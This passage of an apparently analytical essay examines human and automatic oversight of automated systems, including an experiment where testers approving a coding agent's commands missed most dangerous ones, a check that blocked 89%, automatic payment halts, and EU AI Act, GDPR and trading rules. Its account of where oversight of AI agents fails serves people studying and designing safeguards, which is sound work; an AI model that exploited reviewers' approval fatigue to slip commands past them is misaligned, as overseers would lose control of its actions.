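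A planted error can help distinguish a better agent from a less attentive reviewer, because it is wrong however good the agent has become. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request, partway through a coding session, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Testers may reasonably have inferred from 50 harmless requests that the next would be harmless too, but this led them to miss almost every dangerous one.

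An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% (6 of 116) of those it let through, so a person reviewing after the check would have added very little. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with the automatic check, and it does not report the check's false alarm rate in this test.

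People who carefully review an agent's code may still overlook its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. The freedom developers gave their agents also varied more between developers than between activities, which suggests that it depends more on personal preference than on the risk of the task. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

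The insurer cannot settle the question from the approval rate alone. Suppose its reviewer used to stop 3% of claims and now stops 1%. If independent audits show that the error rate in incoming claims has fallen by a similar proportion, she has good reason to stop fewer. If they still show eight errors per 1,000 claims, she has probably become less careful. The insurer could then rotate reviewers or recheck long runs of approvals, as Yu and colleagues suggest, but they did not test either measure in their study.

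Relaxing review can also be hard to reverse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires, and that training on people's feedback may reinforce poor oversight. An insurer that expects to tighten review again should keep some staff in practice, and the random audits can help with this.

### When a person would be too slow

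Some failures do too much damage before anyone can respond. If the lender pays out 2,000 loans an hour and can afford to unwind only 100 bad ones, it has three minutes to stop a fault that makes every loan bad. Staff who need hours to notice a fault cannot stop it in time, so the system has to stop automatically.

An automatic stop needs a limit that ordinary variation rarely reaches. The insurer's check catches 1,384 wrong scores a year, or about 0.7 per working hour. If errors occur independently, a rule that halts payments after six catches in an hour would trigger by chance about once in six years. If extraction fails on every claim, as it did after the hospital redesigned its forms, the check catches about 15 wrong scores an hour, so payments stop after roughly 24 minutes. By then about six wrong payments have gone out, costing $60,000 instead of the $6 million lost in a full week. A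 fault that also disabled the check would not trigger this rule, so the insurer still needs its limit on total daily payments.

The system also needs a safe way to stop. Halting payments for an afternoon is usually harmless, but a ship in a strong current may have to hold its position or move to open water. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes rules under which a ship that exceeds its operating limits enters a fallback state chosen in advance, and a person can take control at any time. Safe automatic maneuvers give the operator time to understand the situation before taking over.

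Returning control to a person is a weaker fallback if that person isn't ready to take over. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to rely on manual approval alone, although repeated blocks may make users more alert than the testers were.

Only a person who has found the cause of the fault should restart the system. Once the insurer halts payments, the check has no new claims to examine, so it finds no errors. A system that restarted itself after an hour without errors would treat the lack of data as evidence that the fault was gone.

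## What does the law require, and what can estimates add?

So far the insurer has paid for human review only where it saves more than it costs. Some laws remove that choice. A *fixed duty* requires a person to have a particular role, regardless of the calculated savings. A *risk-based duty* requires a company to match its oversight to the risk, so the company has to assess the risk first.

### The EU AI Act

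The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review notes that these include programs for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. A lender therefore could not avoid the duties by adding a loan officer. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

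The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out duties for the *provider*, the company that puts a system on the market. The provider must identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep the assessment up to date with data from actual use. Any remaining risk must be one the provider judges acceptable. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

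The Act gives no figure for an acceptable risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the phrase through older principles, including ALARP, which requires companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, a company can refuse a measure because of its cost only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. That test is stricter than the insurer's threshold, under which it skips reviewing an unflagged claim because the review costs $20 and saves about $11. If "grossly" meant three times the benefit, the insurer would have to review every claim.

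Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. The article does not generally require a person to review every output, so monitoring or sampling may be enough where the risk is low.

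The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of *deployers*, the companies that use a system. Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for estimating a propagation probability because a borrower can take longer than that to default. The lender should keep what it needs for longer if data protection law allows.

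None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. This gives a provider a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer.

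### Who must step in, and when

The AI Act's clearest fixed duty concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it treats the check as disproportionate. Police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a biometric search of recorded material.

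As with the insurer's check and its reviewer, a second person adds less protection if the same lookalikes fool both. Only a test can show how much the legally required number of people helps.

The Omnibus leaves the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in place. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. When a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. An applicant whom the lender's program has declined can therefore ask for a person to intervene, even if the program is almost always right.

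A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person signs off on it. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends treating a system as automated when its operators rely heavily on its suggestions. The Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of police in Durham, England, who made the final custody decisions but frequently followed a program's prediction of who would reoffend.

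Article 20 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints about removals and suspensions by automated means alone, and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. This rules out an appeal process run entirely by AI, like the one some Meta users described. It is less clear that a person has to read every complaint.

In share trading, EU rules require staff to monitor algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds and a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once. At the rate Knight Capital lost money, a five-second delay would have cost about $800,000. But a fast alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and the desk covering for Citigroup's monitoring team did not act on 284 alerts. The US market access rule, which Knight broke, relies more on automatic controls. Brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits,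 but they set those limits themselves.

Since July 2026, California has required driverless-car companies to let emergency crews near a car speak to a remote human operator and to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency services. Waymo already had a hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but one call still lasted 53 minutes. A company can give crews access to an operator, as the law requires, and still have too few operators.

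The EU's Medical Device Regulation leaves more to the manufacturer, which must manage risks throughout a device's life and reduce them as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk balance. It does not generally require a clinician to check each output. The AI Act's duties will apply to high-risk devices from August 2028, though the Commission can limit them where device law already gives equivalent protection.

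| Rule | What the law fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification (AI Act) | Two people confirm a match | How to train and test them |
| Significant automated decisions (GDPR) | A person steps in on request, if the company relies on a contract or consent | How to organize the review |
| Complaints to platforms (Digital Services Act) | Qualified staff supervise decisions | How many complaints a person reads |
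| Algorithmic trading (EU) | Staff monitor trading and can cancel all orders | Staffing and most alarm limits |
| Market access (US) | Automatic limits on orders | The size of the limits |
| Driverless cars (California) | Emergency crews can reach a remote operator | The number of operators |
| Medical devices (EU) | A risk management process | Whether clinicians check each output |
| Other high-risk AI (AI Act) | People can oversee and stop the system | The amount and place of review |

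### What the lender could put on file

Many companies have little evidence that their oversight works. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible but not how many errors they catch. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which the lender can estimate.

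Its file might contain these figures, most of which come from earlier examples:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3% | 2% to 4% | 30 errors in 1,000 audited applications |
| Propagation probability | 17% | 7% to 29% | 6 of 40 logged failures executed |
| Officers' detection rate | 60% | 50% to 69% | 60 of 100 seeded errors caught |

If every executed failure causes harm, the failure rate and the propagation probability together imply about five harmful cases per 1,000 applications, with a range of roughly two to ten. Multiplying this estimate by the share of errors the lender's officers miss would count their work twice, because the propagation probability already reflects it.

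The lender should also record in the file which results would prompt a change. It might add a second officer if the detection rate falls below 50%, and suspend the program if the estimate rises above ten harmful cases per 1,000. It should set these limits before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose limits it has already met. It also needs enough seeded errors to judge whether the detection rate is below 50%, since six catches out of ten would leave a plausible range of 31% to 83% for that rate.

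No single company can fill in the whole file. The provider can test its program, but the detection rate depends on the lender's officers, their screens and their workload. A provider that assumed 85% for every customer would repeat Boeing's mistake with pilots. Article 26 could help, because it requires deployers to send providers monitoring information where relevant. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules meet the AI Act's general monitoring duty by following those rules, so a bank might keep its evidence in another form.

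The AI Act does not require Bayesian estimates or any other particular method, but estimates are useful because a regulator can check them. For example, a regulator can test a claim that officers catch 60% of seeded errors more easily than a claim that oversight is "appropriate".

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are unable to do what most of them require. He also argued that these policies legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can justify adopting a bad algorithm by putting a person nominally in charge. That person may then take the blame when the algorithm goes wrong.

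The experiments on automation bias support the first part of his argument, and Britain's 2020 exam grades illustrate the second. When the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize grades, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

One reply is to test reviewers before relying on them, because whether people can do the job varies by task. The insurer's reviewer caught 80% of extraction errors when she had the original documents and 30% when she did not. A company that had to publish such results could not present review without the documents as a strong safeguard. Green's own proposal is similar. It requires an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its oversight works, and the public must then review and approve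 the plan.

Testing does not fully answer Green's criticism, though. Seeded errors leave out faults that nobody has thought of, so a good score could give the false reassurance he warns about. Testing reviewers also cannot show whether the system has the right aim, and the health program that predicted costs had the wrong one. A test protects people only if failing it has consequences. If the lender would keep its program whatever the officers scored, Green's criticism applies in full.

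### When other people bear the loss

A company that minimizes its own costs may protect its own money well and other people's money very little. Suppose the lender declines 10,000 applicants, 5% of them wrongly. Each wrong refusal costs the lender $300 in lost profit and the applicant $3,000, for example in earnings she loses because she cannot replace her van. Reviewing a refusal costs $20, and reviews find half of the mistakes.

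| | Lender's loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per mistake found | $300 | $3,300 |
| Error rate at which review pays | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Net result of reviewing all 10,000 | −$125,000 | +$625,000 |

The lender could estimate every probability correctly and still choose no review. The correction is to use the social loss, which includes the applicant's $3,000. But someone has to put a value on the applicant's loss, and the lender has no financial reason to find out how large it is. Money is also a poor measure of the harm. If the same refusal costs a well-paid applicant more in lost earnings, ranking files strictly by dollar loss would put that applicant's file ahead of a poorer applicant's for review.

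Compensation would make the lender take applicants' losses into account, but only if applicants claim it. If one wronged applicant in 20 claimed, each would have to receive $60,000 for the lender to bear the average loss of $3,000 per wronged applicant. Few legal systems would award that much for a $3,000 loss.

An independent auditor can look for mistakes that no one has complained about if she chooses her own sample and it includes declined applications. She is less independent if the lender pays her and can replace her. For credit scoring, the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance, so the lender cannot assume that an outsider has checked the program. Someone must also be able to act on what the auditor finds. Gaube and colleagues describe a separate compliance layer of oversight in which, for example, a hospital's compliance officer can order developers to retrain a model.

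### Rights and average loss

Unfair treatment can go unnoticed even when everyone's losses are counted. Suppose 9,000 applicants belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority. One program wrongly declines 2% of each group, or 200 people. Another wrongly declines 1% of the majority and 10% of the minority, or 190 people. If every mistake is equally harmful, the second program has the lower expected loss, but it wrongly declines minority applicants at ten times the rate of majority applicants.

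The lender can detect this by estimating error rates separately for each group, and it can reject any program with too large a gap between groups. It may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to make these estimates. The European Parliament and Council now also allow deployers to use such data to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

Equal error rates would still not settle every complaint. Ofqual's algorithm used schools' past results, so a strong student could get a lower grade because earlier students at her school had done poorly. She could reasonably object that her grade should depend on her own work, even if the algorithm was accurate on average.

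The right to human intervention has a similar basis. Suppose an applicant asks the lender to reconsider, and the chance that its decision was wrong is 0.5%. On the figures above, a review would cost $20 and save about $8 on average, including her losses. Under the threshold formula, the lender would refuse the review, but where the right in Article 22 applies, it has to review her case. She is entitled to have someone hear her objection to a decision that affects her life, even if she is probably mistaken.

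One reasonable objection is that reviewers' time is limited, and an hour spent on weak appeals might have prevented more harm elsewhere. Legislators weigh such trade-offs, as the exceptions to the two-person check show, and providers must judge under Article 9 what risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. But a lender that drops a right in order to save $12 is deciding in its own favor, not publicly and for everyone as a legislature does.

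Estimates can still show how well the lender respects the right. The lender can measure how long applicants wait for a hearing and whether officers correct mistakes equally often for different groups. It can also add refusals it knows are wrong to the appeals. If officers reverse only 5% of them, the lender needs better hearings, even if every applicant who asked for a person got one.
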